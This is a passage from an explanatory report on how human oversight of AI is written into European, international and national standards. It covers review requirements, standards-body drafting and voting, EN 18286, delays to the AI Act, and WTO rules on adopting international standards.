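| Override | Replaces a proposed refusal with an approval | Enter the opposite decision and check which one reaches the payment system |
| Reverse | Undoes a refusal that has already taken effect | Cancel last week's refusal and check that the payment and the claimant's record are correct |
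| Safe state transition | Stops the software without causing new harm | Stop it halfway through a batch and check that it neither loses nor refuses any claim |

Tests like these cost little to run, and two inspectors would probably get the same result. They also catch faults that a document review would miss. For example, a screen might accept an override while another program, which copied the recommendation an hour earlier, still sends out the refusal.

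No software test can show whether a reversal would come in time. Where the damage is permanent, as with a refused mortgage, a reverse function is a poor substitute for a check before the decision.

The safe state also needs careful thought, because stopping a system can itself cause harm. Stopping is safe for a paper shredder, but AESIA's other main example is an insulin pump controlled by AI, which could leave the patient without insulin if it stopped. A safer response to a fault might be to return to a fixed dose set by the doctor and sound an alarm. Even in the benefits office, stopping the software leaves 2,000 people a day waiting unless staff can process claims by hand.

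### Biometric reviewers

Remote biometric identification takes up more than two pages, much more than automation bias does. The five clauses cover preventing unreviewed outputs, the review process and its interface, the independence of reviewers, documentation, and competence.

"Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" is the clearest sign of prior approval in the contents list. It suggests that the software itself should withhold a match until reviewers have finished. A staff handbook rule would have the same purpose, but a hurried employee could ignore it.

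The clause on independence implements the word "separately" in Article 14. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 1%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 10%. In practice the result would fall in between, because both people are looking at the same blurry picture. An interface can at least hide the first answer until the second reviewer has entered theirs.

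The draft ends with requirements for instructions and technical documentation, followed by an annex that matches its clauses to the AI Act. Suppliers should read that annex closely because an earlier JTC 21 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), requires a provider whose chosen standard does not fully cover a legal requirement to document the gap and justify its own solution with objective evidence.

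### The international documents

The international committee, SC 42, began with a more technical question, whether anyone can control the system at all. It addressed this in ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification also known as ISO/IEC TS 8200. The document calls controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight". To be controllable, a system must show its state to whoever controls it, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

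Either condition can fail without the other. The gas software might display the pressure correctly but fail to close the valve when commanded, or it might carry out every command while showing a reading from ten minutes ago. The worst version of the first failure is what the specification calls an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for example because communication has broken down. A stop button that relies on the same failed connection won't work either.

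The specification defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. It helpfully counts uncertain states as unsafe, so an operator who cannot tell whether the valve is open should assume the system is not safe. A stable reading is not enough to show that the system is safe, because a system can remain stable in an unsafe state.

TS 8200 also describes the transfer of control, in which one controller releases the parts of the interface that accept commands and another takes them over. The second controller may have to confirm the handover. For example, if the gas software releases control at second 5 and the operator takes over at second 25, nobody controls the valve for 20 seconds. A standard could require the software to keep the valve in a safe position until the operator confirms the handover.

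The specification defines the cost of control to include the resources spent, such as time and energy, and any effects on the surroundings. Closing the valve, for example, takes 10 seconds of the operator's time and may cut off the neighbourhood's heating. The document has clauses on estimating the cost of exercising control and of transferring it. An engineer who used them would have most of the figures for the reaction-time calculation.

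However, TS 8200 can only support a requirement for human oversight, not replace one. Its "controller" can be an authorised human or another external agent, and the document expressly leaves open which, so a company could meet both conditions with a second computer program supervising the first. The specification also accepts system logs and debugging tools, which would mean little to a caseworker, as ways of observing a system's state.

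SC 42's second document, ISO/IEC 42105, covers human oversight. It extends TS 8200 and applies to all types of organisation throughout a system's life, so both the supplier and the benefits office could use it. Work on it began in August 2023, according to ISO/IEC's project entry at DIN, and a 12-week vote on the draft opened on 24 November 2025. By the middle of 2026, the German and British catalogues still listed only the November draft.

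Even once published, it would remain guidance. SC 42 may eventually set requirements for organisations. ISO lists an early-stage project that would do so for human-machine teaming, meaning how people and AI systems work together in practice.

TS 8200 helps engineers build controllable systems, and 42105 advises organisations on supervising them. Of the three documents, only the European draft aims to give providers requirements that match Article 14. A country that does not want to wait for the European standard, or that also wants to bind deployers, can write its own clauses.

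### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose a ministry sends its national standards body this sentence for the benefits software:

> A human shall be in the loop.

The sentence uses "shall", the wording of a requirement, but two inspectors could visit the same office and reach opposite conclusions about whether it complies. Any employee would count as "a human", and "in the loop" could mean approving each refusal or receiving a monthly report.

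The JTC 21 draft on quality management defines two terms that help in writing an oversight clause. A requirement is a need or expectation "that is stated and obligatory". The draft omits the words "generally implied" from the ISO definition it is based on, so an auditor cannot rely on unstated expectations. Verification means confirming that the product or organisation has met the requirement, using objective evidence from a test, an inspection, a calculation or a document. A good clause therefore states who must do what, and for which decisions, and produces evidence that can be checked.

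A testable version might have five parts. The numbers are examples, and a committee would have to justify its own.

| Requirement | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|
| The system shall hold every proposed refusal until a designated reviewer records a decision on it. | Submit a test claim, leave it unreviewed and confirm that no refusal goes out. |
| The system shall show the reviewer the claimant's data and the main reasons for the proposal. Overriding shall take no more steps than confirming. | Open several cases, compare the screen with the file and count the steps. |
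| The deployer shall provide at least 4 minutes of reviewer time per case. Cases beyond that capacity shall wait for a reviewer. | Compare daily case numbers with staff rosters, then overload the queue in a test. |
| Every six months, the deployer shall mix 100 fictional cases containing known errors into normal work. Reviewers shall correct at least 90. | Examine the cases, the results and what the deployer did after any failure. |
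| The system shall record its proposal, the reviewer's identity and decision, and the time of each. | Choose 20 cases at random and compare the records with the letters sent. |

The first part specifies that "in the loop" means human-in-the-loop oversight in the strict sense. If the ministry had wanted human-on-the-loop oversight, the clause would let the refusal take effect and set a time limit for a person to notice and correct a mistake.

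The second part deals with a small but common design problem. If confirming takes one click but overriding takes a form, two menus and a written explanation, a busy reviewer has a reason to agree with the software. Asking for an explanation can be sensible, but the clause should then require one for both choices.

Four of the five parts could be items on a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes checklists as a straightforward way to show compliance but warns that they may not achieve the AI Act's broader goal of reducing risk. A committee could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as a reviewer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. The benefits office might meet all four requirements and still employ reviewers who don't examine the case during their 4 minutes.

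The test with known errors, by contrast, measures whether reviewers catch mistakes, but it costs more. The required score is a policy choice. A score of 90 out of 100 allows reviewers to miss up to one in ten errors of the kind tested. That may be tolerable for small, correctable payments, but the ministry might want a higher score or a second reviewer for decisions that could cause someone to lose their home.

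The deployer must carry out the third and fourth parts, which could be awkward in a standard written mainly for providers. But Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, so a standard can require the provider to state the necessary review time and describe the error test in those instructions. The benefits office would then have a legal duty to follow them.

The supplier, however, has a commercial interest in specifying a short review time. If its instructions require 4 minutes per case, the customer has to pay 23 reviewers, while a competitor that requires only 1 minute can offer the same work with 6. The clause therefore also has to specify how the supplier measures the review time, on which cases and with what kind of reviewer.

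## How a national standards body drafts a standard with industry

The suppliers who would prefer a short review time would probably sit on the committee that decides how to measure it. Standards bodies accept this because suppliers know how the software behaves and will have to build to the standard. The procedure is slow, and much of it exists to stop any one group from deciding the text alone.

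Suppose the ministry asks its national standards body to turn the benefits clause into a full standard on reviewing automated refusals. The times below are rough figures for international and European projects.

| Stage | Who acts | What industry contributes | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Someone submits a scope and the members vote on it | Evidence of demand, often an outline | About 3 months |
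| Committee formation | The standards body picks a committee and calls for experts | Experts' time and, in some countries, a fee | Up to 3 months |
| Working draft | An editor and a working group write the text | Draft clauses and test experience | 1 to 2 years |
| Public enquiry | Anyone comments and national bodies vote | Detailed comments | 12 weeks |
| Comment resolution | The editor answers each comment and the group settles disputes | Experts who defend or drop their comments | 1 to 6 months |
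| Final vote | National bodies vote on a fixed text | Arguments in the mirror committees | About 2 months |
| Publication | The standards body issues and sells the text | Purchases | Weeks |
| Periodic review | Members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it | Reports of problems in use | At least every 5 years |

A purely national standard can be finished sooner because no other country has to vote on it. The national committee approves the text after a public comment period, which should last at least 60 days under the World Trade Organization's code of practice for standards bodies.

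### From proposal to working draft

National bodies often let the public comment on a project before it starts. For example, BSI's web page *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* gives the scope of a proposed CEN guide to the AI Act standards and lists it under ART/1, the British AI committee.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two international bodies' procedural rules, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote. Four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also name an expert to work on it. The second condition screens out proposals that have enough votes but too few experts to draft them. SC 42 held a ballot of this kind until 20 April 2026 on its requirements for human-machine teaming, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

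In Europe, a proposal can also stop national work. Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* explains that once CEN takes up a subject, its members observe a "standstill" and put their efforts into the European text. A national body in an EU country therefore cannot start a competing standard on human oversight while JTC 21 is writing one.

A working group drafts the standard. According to *How we work*, by CEN/TC 278, the European committee on intelligent transport, national members nominate the experts in these groups. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, and some national bodies, including DIN, also charge for a committee seat. An expert who spends three hours a week on the work for two years contributes about 300 hours. A large software company can treat that time as a cost of selling to governments, but a charity for benefit claimants would lose the equivalent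 of eight weeks of one employee's work.

Measurements are often industry's most useful contribution. Suppose one supplier has timed 5,000 reviews and found a median of one minute, while a charity believes that a careful review takes much longer but has no figures. The committee might well write "one minute" into the draft only because nobody has offered another number, even if the supplier's reviewers were missing half the errors. A ministry that wants a different result would do well to pay for its own trial before the working group meets.

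JTC 21 keeps its drafts confidential, so outsiders see little of this stage. A claimant, for example, could not find out who had proposed the one-minute figure. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

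### What counts as consensus

Standards bodies require consensus rather than unanimity. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned, whereas unanimity means no negative votes. The committee must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

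Each part of the definition leaves room for judgement. If the charity objects to the one-minute figure at one meeting and then stops attending, its opposition is not sustained. If a supplier dislikes the layout of a table, the issue is not substantial. It is hardest to decide whether the charity is an "important part" of the interests concerned, since it has one expert in the room and the suppliers may have ten. Judged by numbers it would be marginal, but it may be the only member that represents the people whose payments are at stake.

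Consensus can also produce vague text. Two groups that cannot agree on whether to require one minute or four may both accept "sufficient time", which an inspector would have no way to check.

### Public enquiry and comment resolution

During the public enquiry, the national bodies collect comments from anyone with an interest, and the mirror committees decide what each country will submit. Comments usually go into a table with the clause number, the objection and a proposed replacement. "Replace 4 minutes with 2, because reviewers in our trial found 95% of errors in that time" is more useful than "Four minutes is too long" because it proposes a specific change and gives a reason the group can test.

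The editor proposes an answer to each comment, such as accepting it, accepting part of it or rejecting it with a reason. In JTC 21, experts who disagree with an answer can file a request for reconsideration, which the working group discusses at a meeting. Discussing only the disputed answers saves a lot of time, but experts have to follow the comment table closely to notice that the editor has rejected an important comment.

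### The voting thresholds

At both the enquiry and the final vote, a CEN member can only approve, disapprove or abstain. CEN and ISO each apply two tests to the result.

An ISO or ISO/IEC draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against. The draft meets the first condition with 70% in favour but fails the second because 30% are against. If eight observer countries also vote in favour, the share against falls to 9 out of 38, or 24%, and the draft passes.

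CEN and CENELEC weigh votes by population as well as counting members. A draft usually needs approval from at least 55% of the members voting, and the approving members' countries must have at least 65% of the combined population of all the countries voting, again without abstentions. If 12 of 20 voting members approve, that is 60% of the members, but the draft fails if their countries have only 240 million of the 450 million people represented, or 53%. A few large countries can therefore block a text that most members want.

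Some guides still give an older rule. Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)*, for instance, mentions a single threshold of 71% of weighted votes. CEN's *Voting policy* explains that CEN introduced separate approval criteria for standards requested by the Commission to comply with a 2022 EU regulation.

CEN allows no technical changes between the final vote and publication, so a national body that finds a mistake at the final vote has to accept it or vote against the whole document.

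After publication, CEN's members must adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The standard is due for review within five years, but a committee can start revising it sooner, and probably should if it covers AI agents.

### EN 18286, from request to citation

The first European standard to complete this process for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work, including testing systems, keeping records and dealing with incidents.

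Since 1985, the EU has limited product laws like the AI Act to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including human oversight and quality management, by April 2025.

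ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, was published in December 2023. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard did not fully match the final text of the Act. JTC 21 therefore had to write a separate standard, with about half of the allowed time already gone.

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays to the Commission. When the April 2025 deadline passed, they told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. JTC 21's presentation to national governments, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), attributed the delays to the technical complexity, the time that consensus takes and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard. The committee had also begun work from a proposed law that Parliament and the Council were still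 changing.

The European Commission then renewed its request. The signed text, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. JTC 21's presentation gives August 2026, but the decision is the legal document. CEN could not have met the 2025 date by its normal procedure, because the deadline was less than ten weeks away and the public enquiry, which takes 12 weeks, had not begun.

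The enquiry on the quality management draft ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Lumenova AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance software. The draft failed, and ETUC reports that too few members voted in favour, that those members represented too small a population, and that the draft drew 1,288 comments.

After the vote failed, the draft went back to the working group. The editor prepared answers to the comments, and the group met in London and online from 2 to 6 March to hear requests for reconsideration. Five eight-hour days would have allowed less than two minutes for each of the 1,288 comments, so the group relied on the editor's answers to settle most of them beforehand.

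The second vote succeeded. It closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication by the end of that month. DIN (2026) lists the German edition, which followed in September, at prices from 149.80 euros.

A provider that bought the standard in August did not yet have a presumption of conformity, because the Commission still had to review the text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission staff had attended the committee's meetings throughout but did no drafting. Their attendance may have helped keep the review short. The Official Journal cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and the presumption has applied since then. The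 European Parliament's timeline lists October as the standard's publication date, but that is the date of the citation.

The process took almost three years and five months from the Commission's first request. Citation came about 18 months after the original deadline for finishing the text.

A supplier of benefits software that follows EN 18286 can presume that it meets the Act's quality management requirements in Article 17, but it still has to show separately that it meets the human oversight requirements in Article 14. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions that the standard touches on human oversight, but a well-run company can still sell software that gives a caseworker no practical way to disagree with it.

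### How missing standards delayed the law

The Act's rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. By that summer, none of the requested standards had completed the process. Providers would have had to prove that they complied with the Act's short, general articles, and many of the authorities and outside assessors who would judge this were not ready either.

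In response, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the Annex III rules by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. Recital 2 attributes a heavier burden than expected to the delayed standards and to late national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment.

Sources differ on when the EU adopted the regulation. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, but the official text lists Parliament's position on 16 June and the decision of the Council of the EU on 29 June, and the act is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. The original rules would have started to apply six days later.

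The benefits claimant must wait 16 more months before the Act requires the software to have a working override. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 lost some of the advantage of being early. The committee's delays contributed to the postponement of this legal protection, although no committee had voted for it. A country that plans to rely on standards could reduce this risk by writing a usable minimum requirement into the law, such as the power to override, and leaving only the finer detail to the committee.

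The human oversight draft might still be cited in the Official Journal before the Annex III rules apply. EN 18286 was cited almost nine months after its enquiry ended. The German comment period on the oversight draft closed on 7 October 2026, so at the same pace the draft would be cited around the end of June 2027, five months before the rules apply. Another failed vote or a slower Commission review could use up those five months. The Commission may also have to extend its request, which expires on 28 February 2027.

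### CEN-CENELEC's exceptional measures

CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed up work on the AI standards in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September their technical boards postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later they adopted a package of measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. According to ETUC, the package lets a draft be published without a final vote if the enquiry vote is positive, and it asks JTC 21 to form small groups of already active experts to finish the most delayed texts.

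The measures drew immediate objections. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved in the work opposed them. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, noted warnings from committee members that the fast track could undermine consensus.

Skipping the final vote saves about two months, but the national bodies will have approved only the draft as it stood before comments were resolved. If the enquiry draft required four minutes per review and the editor then changed it to "sufficient time", no country would get a vote on the change.

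The small drafting groups carry a greater risk of producing a one-sided draft, because a consumer group's expert who attends one meeting in three is less likely to count as "already active" than a supplier's full-time standards manager. A later enquiry can correct such a draft, but the members would then be arguing against finished text.

Neither measure reduces a standard's legal force, since the Commission can cite a European standard produced by the shorter route. But the first measure could not help EN 18286, because the enquiry vote on that draft was negative.

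### Zero drafts and agent standards in the United States

NIST has tried to save time at the start of the process. In 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares from public input and offers to private standards bodies as a starting point. The project's first topics were documentation for AI models and datasets, and methods for testing and evaluating AI systems.

A company or charity can comment on a zero draft without joining a committee or paying a fee. NIST edits the text, so the commenters do not need to agree. The private standards body then runs its own process and can rewrite or drop the draft.

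Starting from a zero draft written by a government agency does little to weaken consensus on the final standard, because the usual votes still take place. The risk is that a committee short of time may never question the structure and definitions the agency chose. For example, if a zero draft on human oversight treated oversight as a matter of screen design, the committee might work on the interface for two years and never discuss staffing.

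A zero draft has no legal force. American law directs federal agencies to use private consensus standards where practical, but it gives companies no general equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity.

For AI agents, NIST mostly brings people together. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, alongside research on their security and identity. Identity matters for human oversight because, when a manager must approve an agent's payments, the approval is only as reliable as the payment system's ability to tell the manager's consent from a message the agent wrote. Companies that build agents can agree on a protocol for this within months. But unless they involve the people whose accounts the agents will use, the protocol may record consent accurately without checking whether the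 manager had time to read the request.

### Publicly available specifications

If the ministry with the benefits clause does not want to wait three years, BSI offers a faster product called a publicly available specification (PAS). A sponsor, which can be a company or a government department, pays for the work, and BSI convenes a steering group and holds a public consultation. The project often takes about a year.

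The sponsor pays for speed and influence over the scope, but BSI keeps control of the process and the final text. A PAS needs less agreement than a full standard, and no other country has to approve it. If the sponsor were the software supplier, claimants would have good reason to ask who chose the steering group.

ISO has its own version of the Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which the responsible committee can approve without a wider enquiry. It expires after three years unless the committee extends it, and it can last six years at most. After that, the committee has to turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. This suits a subject where practice is still changing, though a supplier may hesitate to redesign its product around a text that could be withdrawn.

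The ministry could require its benefits software to follow a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) as soon as it was published. But a PAS is not a European standard, so following it would not give the software a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

A PAS can also become the first draft of a more widely agreed standard. In 2020, with British government sponsorship, BSI published PAS 1883, which covers how to describe the conditions in which an automated vehicle can operate. ISO covered the same subject in a full standard, ISO 34503, published in 2023. The benefits ministry could try the same approach by using its PAS in British offices for two years and bringing the error rates to the international committee. By then it would have its own measurements to compare with the supplier's one-minute figure.

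## The case for adopting international standards unchanged

A country can avoid most of this drafting by publishing an international standard as its own. The ICC wants governments to do so wherever possible. This is unsurprising, since many of the more than 45 million companies it represents would bear the cost of differing national rules. Small firms and small countries also have good reasons to agree.

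### One standard for every market

Suppose a small firm with annual sales of 2 million euros sells benefits software in ten countries, each with its own standard for human oversight. One standard requires a written reason for every override, and another requires the reviewer's name on the letter to the claimant. The firm has to build, test and document a version for each country. At 30,000 euros per version, that costs 300,000 euros, or 15% of its annual sales. The same amount is only 0.15% of sales for a competitor that sells 200 million euros' worth a year. If all ten countries used the same standard, the small firm would need only one version, which would cost 30,000 euros, or 1.5% of its sales.

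The ICC makes a similar argument but gives no figures. The real saving would probably be smaller than in the example, because the firm has to adapt its software to each country's language and benefits law anyway.

AI products also tend to combine parts from several countries. The benefits software might use a language model from one supplier, an identity check from another and screens built by a local firm. If the three suppliers understand "override" differently, the firm that assembles the product has to find and fix the mismatch. The ICC lists differences in terminology as one cause of fragmentation, though it admits that nobody yet knows how much they matter in practice.

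For a small country, the best argument is that it has too few experts to write every standard itself. A country with a dozen people who know how to test human oversight cannot staff a committee on every subject that SC 42 covers. It can send two of them to SC 42 and use other countries' work on the rest. If an engineer in Korea finds a fault in the standard, the correction reaches every country that uses the text. The drawback is that any undetected fault also affects all of those countries.

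The ICC concedes that standards often grow out of the needs of companies that develop and use AI, not the needs of regulators. This is a serious concession for human oversight, because the person who most needs a working override is the claimant, who neither develops nor uses the software. To address this, the ICC proposes that the law set the goal and that regulators accept conformity with a standard as sufficient proof of meeting it. For example, a legislature could require that a person be able to correct a wrong refusal, and refer to an international standard for the method. This only works if the standard contains a method that can achieve the goal.

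### Identical, modified and non-equivalent adoption

Countries often say they have "adopted" an international standard when they have changed it. ISO/IEC Guide 21-1, *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), sets out how standards bodies should label their adoptions. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in October 2023, so it still applies.

In an identical adoption, the national body keeps the technical content and structure of the international standard. It may correct misprints, replace "lifts" with "elevators" or add an advisory annex. Anything acceptable under the international standard must be acceptable under the national one, and the reverse must also hold. The guide calls this the "vice versa principle". In a modified adoption, the national body changes the technical content but marks and explains each change. If it doesn't clearly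 identify its changes, or keeps only a minority of the international provisions, the national standard is "not equivalent" and does not count as an adoption.

Suppose an international standard required "sufficient time" for each review. A national body might treat that clause in several ways:

| What the national body does | Type of adoption | Does an office that meets the international text also meet the national one? |
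|---|---|---|
| Adds an annex with advice on estimating review times | Identical | Yes |
| Requires at least 4 minutes, and marks and explains the change | Modified | Only if it already allows 4 minutes |
| Rewrites the clause around its own method and does not mark the change | Not equivalent | Nobody can tell without comparing the texts |

An office that allows 4 minutes would probably also meet the international text, so the second version is compatible in one direction. A later section describes designs that use this one-way compatibility.

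The guide favors identical adoption because small changes to the international text can make national versions incompatible. If one country required reviewers to type a reason for every override, and another banned free-text notes about claimants to protect their privacy, the same screen could not satisfy both countries. The firm would again have to build separate versions.

Where a country needs a change, the guide says the change should be easy to see. People tend to remove a visible deviation because they keep asking whether it is still necessary, but a hidden one can remain after it is no longer needed. Only an identical adoption may carry the international number, so a buyer who sees "AS ISO/IEC 42001" on an Australian standard knows that its requirements are the same as the international ones.

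### ISO/IEC 42001 as a test case

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, shows how quickly identical adoption can spread. Australia adopted it in February 2024, two months after publication, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025). New Zealand later adopted it as *NZS ISO/IEC 42001:2025* (Standards New Zealand, 2025), after a committee from government, industry and academia considered it.

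CEN approved the text without modification on 13 March 2026. Its members in 34 countries, including Britain, then had until September to adopt it. If they all met the deadline, at least 36 countries now share one text.

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. Senior managers have to write an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation then decides which risks it will accept, assesses how its systems affect people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Standards Australia lists human oversight among the subjects that the controls in an annex cover.

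Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for four of its AI services in November 2024 and passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings. Customers in Australia and Germany can check that certificate against their own national standards because the requirements are the same.

Article 6.1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires governments to accept conformity assessments from other member countries "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. Accreditation against international guides counts as a sign that the foreign certifier is competent. A certificate is therefore easier to use abroad when both countries have adopted the same text, but a regulator who distrusts the certifier can still refuse it.

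The main objection to relying on 42001 is that it governs how an organisation manages AI, not whether the person overseeing a particular system can stop it. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it can leave out a listed control if it documents a justification. The standard's definition of a control includes a note that controls may not always have the intended effect.

A benefits supplier could hold a valid certificate while its software loses every override on the way to the payment system. The auditor would check whether the supplier had a process for finding such faults, but might not enter an override and check that it reached the payment system. The certificate also would not cover the benefits office, where the caseworker has 300 files to get through.

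According to the ICC, organisations with high-risk systems must put system-level controls in place. This is stronger than the standard's own wording, which lets an organisation exclude a control if it justifies doing so. Standards Australia is more cautious in *New AI Management System standard discussed in recent live event*. It expects 42001 to be enough for most organisations' internal governance, which is separate from legal requirements, but says that companies that make devices containing AI or automate financial recommendations may also have to meet other standards.

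Supporters can fairly reply that one standard need not do everything. A country could adopt 42001 to cover the organisation and another international document, such as the specification on controllability, to cover the system, both unchanged. The ICC itself recommends companions to 42001 on risk, impact assessment, data quality and security. But none of those it names is specifically about human oversight, so a country that followed its list would still lack a standard for that.

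Another limit is that following 42001 alone brings no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. CEN approved 42001 as a European standard, but it is not a harmonised one, and nobody intends it to become one under the Act. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for that purpose instead.

The ICC sees this as the fragmentation it warned about, with two documents setting "overlapping but slightly differing technical requirements". Europe could instead have asked SC 42 to add what the Act needed, so that every country benefited. But SC 42's members include many countries with no such law, which would have had little reason to accept duties written for Europe's. Much of the paperwork a supplier prepares for one standard will probably serve for the other.

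### What the WTO rules require

Advocates of international standards can also appeal to trade law. Suppose a country wants to require every AI-controlled insulin pump on sale to let the patient override a dose. This rule would be a technical regulation because compliance would be mandatory. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement, the country must use relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete as a basis for the rule, unless they would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective.

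Under Article 2.5, countries benefit from following international standards. A country has to justify a regulation that may significantly affect trade if another government asks. But if the regulation accords with the international standard and serves an objective named in the agreement, it is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another government can try to prove otherwise.

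The named objectives are national security, preventing deceptive practices, and protecting the environment and the health or safety of people, animals and plants. A rule for the insulin pump clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a rule against unfair loan refusals does, because the list does not mention fundamental rights. Such a rule could still be legitimate, since the list is open-ended, but the presumption covers only the named objectives. The legal advantage of following an international standard is therefore least certain for decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, which are among the main targets of laws on human oversight.

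A country that departs from the international standard, or finds that none exists, has extra work to do under Article 2.9 if its rule may significantly affect trade. It must:

- publish an early notice of the planned regulation;
- notify other members, through the WTO's secretariat, of the products covered and the reasons;
- identify on request, where possible, the parts that deviate from international standards;
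- allow time for written comments and take them into account.

The country can still go ahead. In an urgent case, such as a pump already injuring patients, it could act first and notify the others immediately afterwards.

Annex 3 contains a similar code for standards bodies, including private ones. A body that follows the code also has to base its standards on international ones, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate. But the code gives "an insufficient level of protection" as an example of a good reason to depart from them. A national committee could rely on those words if it thought an international standard's override requirement was too weak to protect patients. It would have to announce, as far as practicable, that its draft deviated, and explain why if a standards body in another country asked.

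Article 2.4 does not contain the same example. Its examples are climate, geography and fundamental technological problems, which have little to do with whether a patient can stop a pump. But the list begins with "for instance", so a government could still argue that a standard protects patients too weakly. How hard it would be to win that argument depends on who has the burden of proof.

### The sardines ruling

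A 1989 European regulation let companies sell preserved fish as "sardines" only if it came from *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. An international food standard also reserved the plain name for that species, but it allowed 20 others to carry the name with a qualifier, such as the country or area they came from. Peru, which exported one of the 20, brought a complaint to the WTO. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled on it in *European Communities* (2002).

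Europe argued that it had used the standard as a basis because its regulation contained the rule about *Sardina pilchardus*. It also claimed that a "rational relationship" between the two texts was enough. The Appellate Body rejected both arguments. It ruled that a country must take account of every part of the standard that concerns the subject of its regulation. At a minimum, the regulation also cannot contradict the standard, and Europe's did because it banned names that the standard allowed.

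The panel that first heard the case had told Europe to prove that the exception applied because the standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body reversed this and put the burden on Peru, as the complaining country. Peru had to prove that Europe had not used the standard as a basis for its regulation, and that the standard was both effective and appropriate for Europe's aims of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition. The Appellate Body thought this was fair because a complainant can demand an explanation under Article 2.5, put questions to the other country's official enquiry point and gather more information during the dispute.

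Peru won anyway because it had already proved its case, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties. The evidence did not show that shoppers in most of Europe understood "sardines" to mean only the one species, so a label such as "Peruvian sardines" would not necessarily mislead them.

Suppose an international standard allowed an insulin pump 60 seconds to carry out an override, and one country banned pumps that took more than 10. Like Europe, the country would be banning something the standard allowed. If an exporter persuaded its government to complain, that government would have to show that 60 seconds was effective and appropriate for protecting patients. Hospital records of patients harmed during that minute would make this very difficult, but if the records showed no such harm, the ban would be hard to defend. A country that plans to depart from an international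 standard should therefore collect evidence before it legislates, even though the other side carries the burden of proof.

A country that writes its own oversight rule because no international standard exists could face a complaint once SC 42 publishes one. The European regulation was older than the WTO agreement, and the Appellate Body still applied Article 2.4 to it.

### AI sold as a service

These rules may not apply to much of the AI that people want to oversee. The agreement covers products and expressly excludes services, which come under a separate WTO agreement. An insulin pump is a product, including its software. But if the benefits software runs on the supplier's computers and the office pays a monthly fee to use it over the internet, it looks more like a service, although the supplier could install almost the same code on the office's machines and sell it outright.

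The agreement dates from the 1990s and gives no test for such cases. A government could argue that its rule on hosted loan software was about a service, so Article 2.4 did not apply. An exporter might answer that the rule laid down characteristics of software, however the customer received it, and neither argument is obviously wrong.

Duties on the deployer fit the agreement's definitions even less well. A rule that every caseworker must have 4 minutes per file concerns how an office works after buying the software, not the product or how a company makes it.

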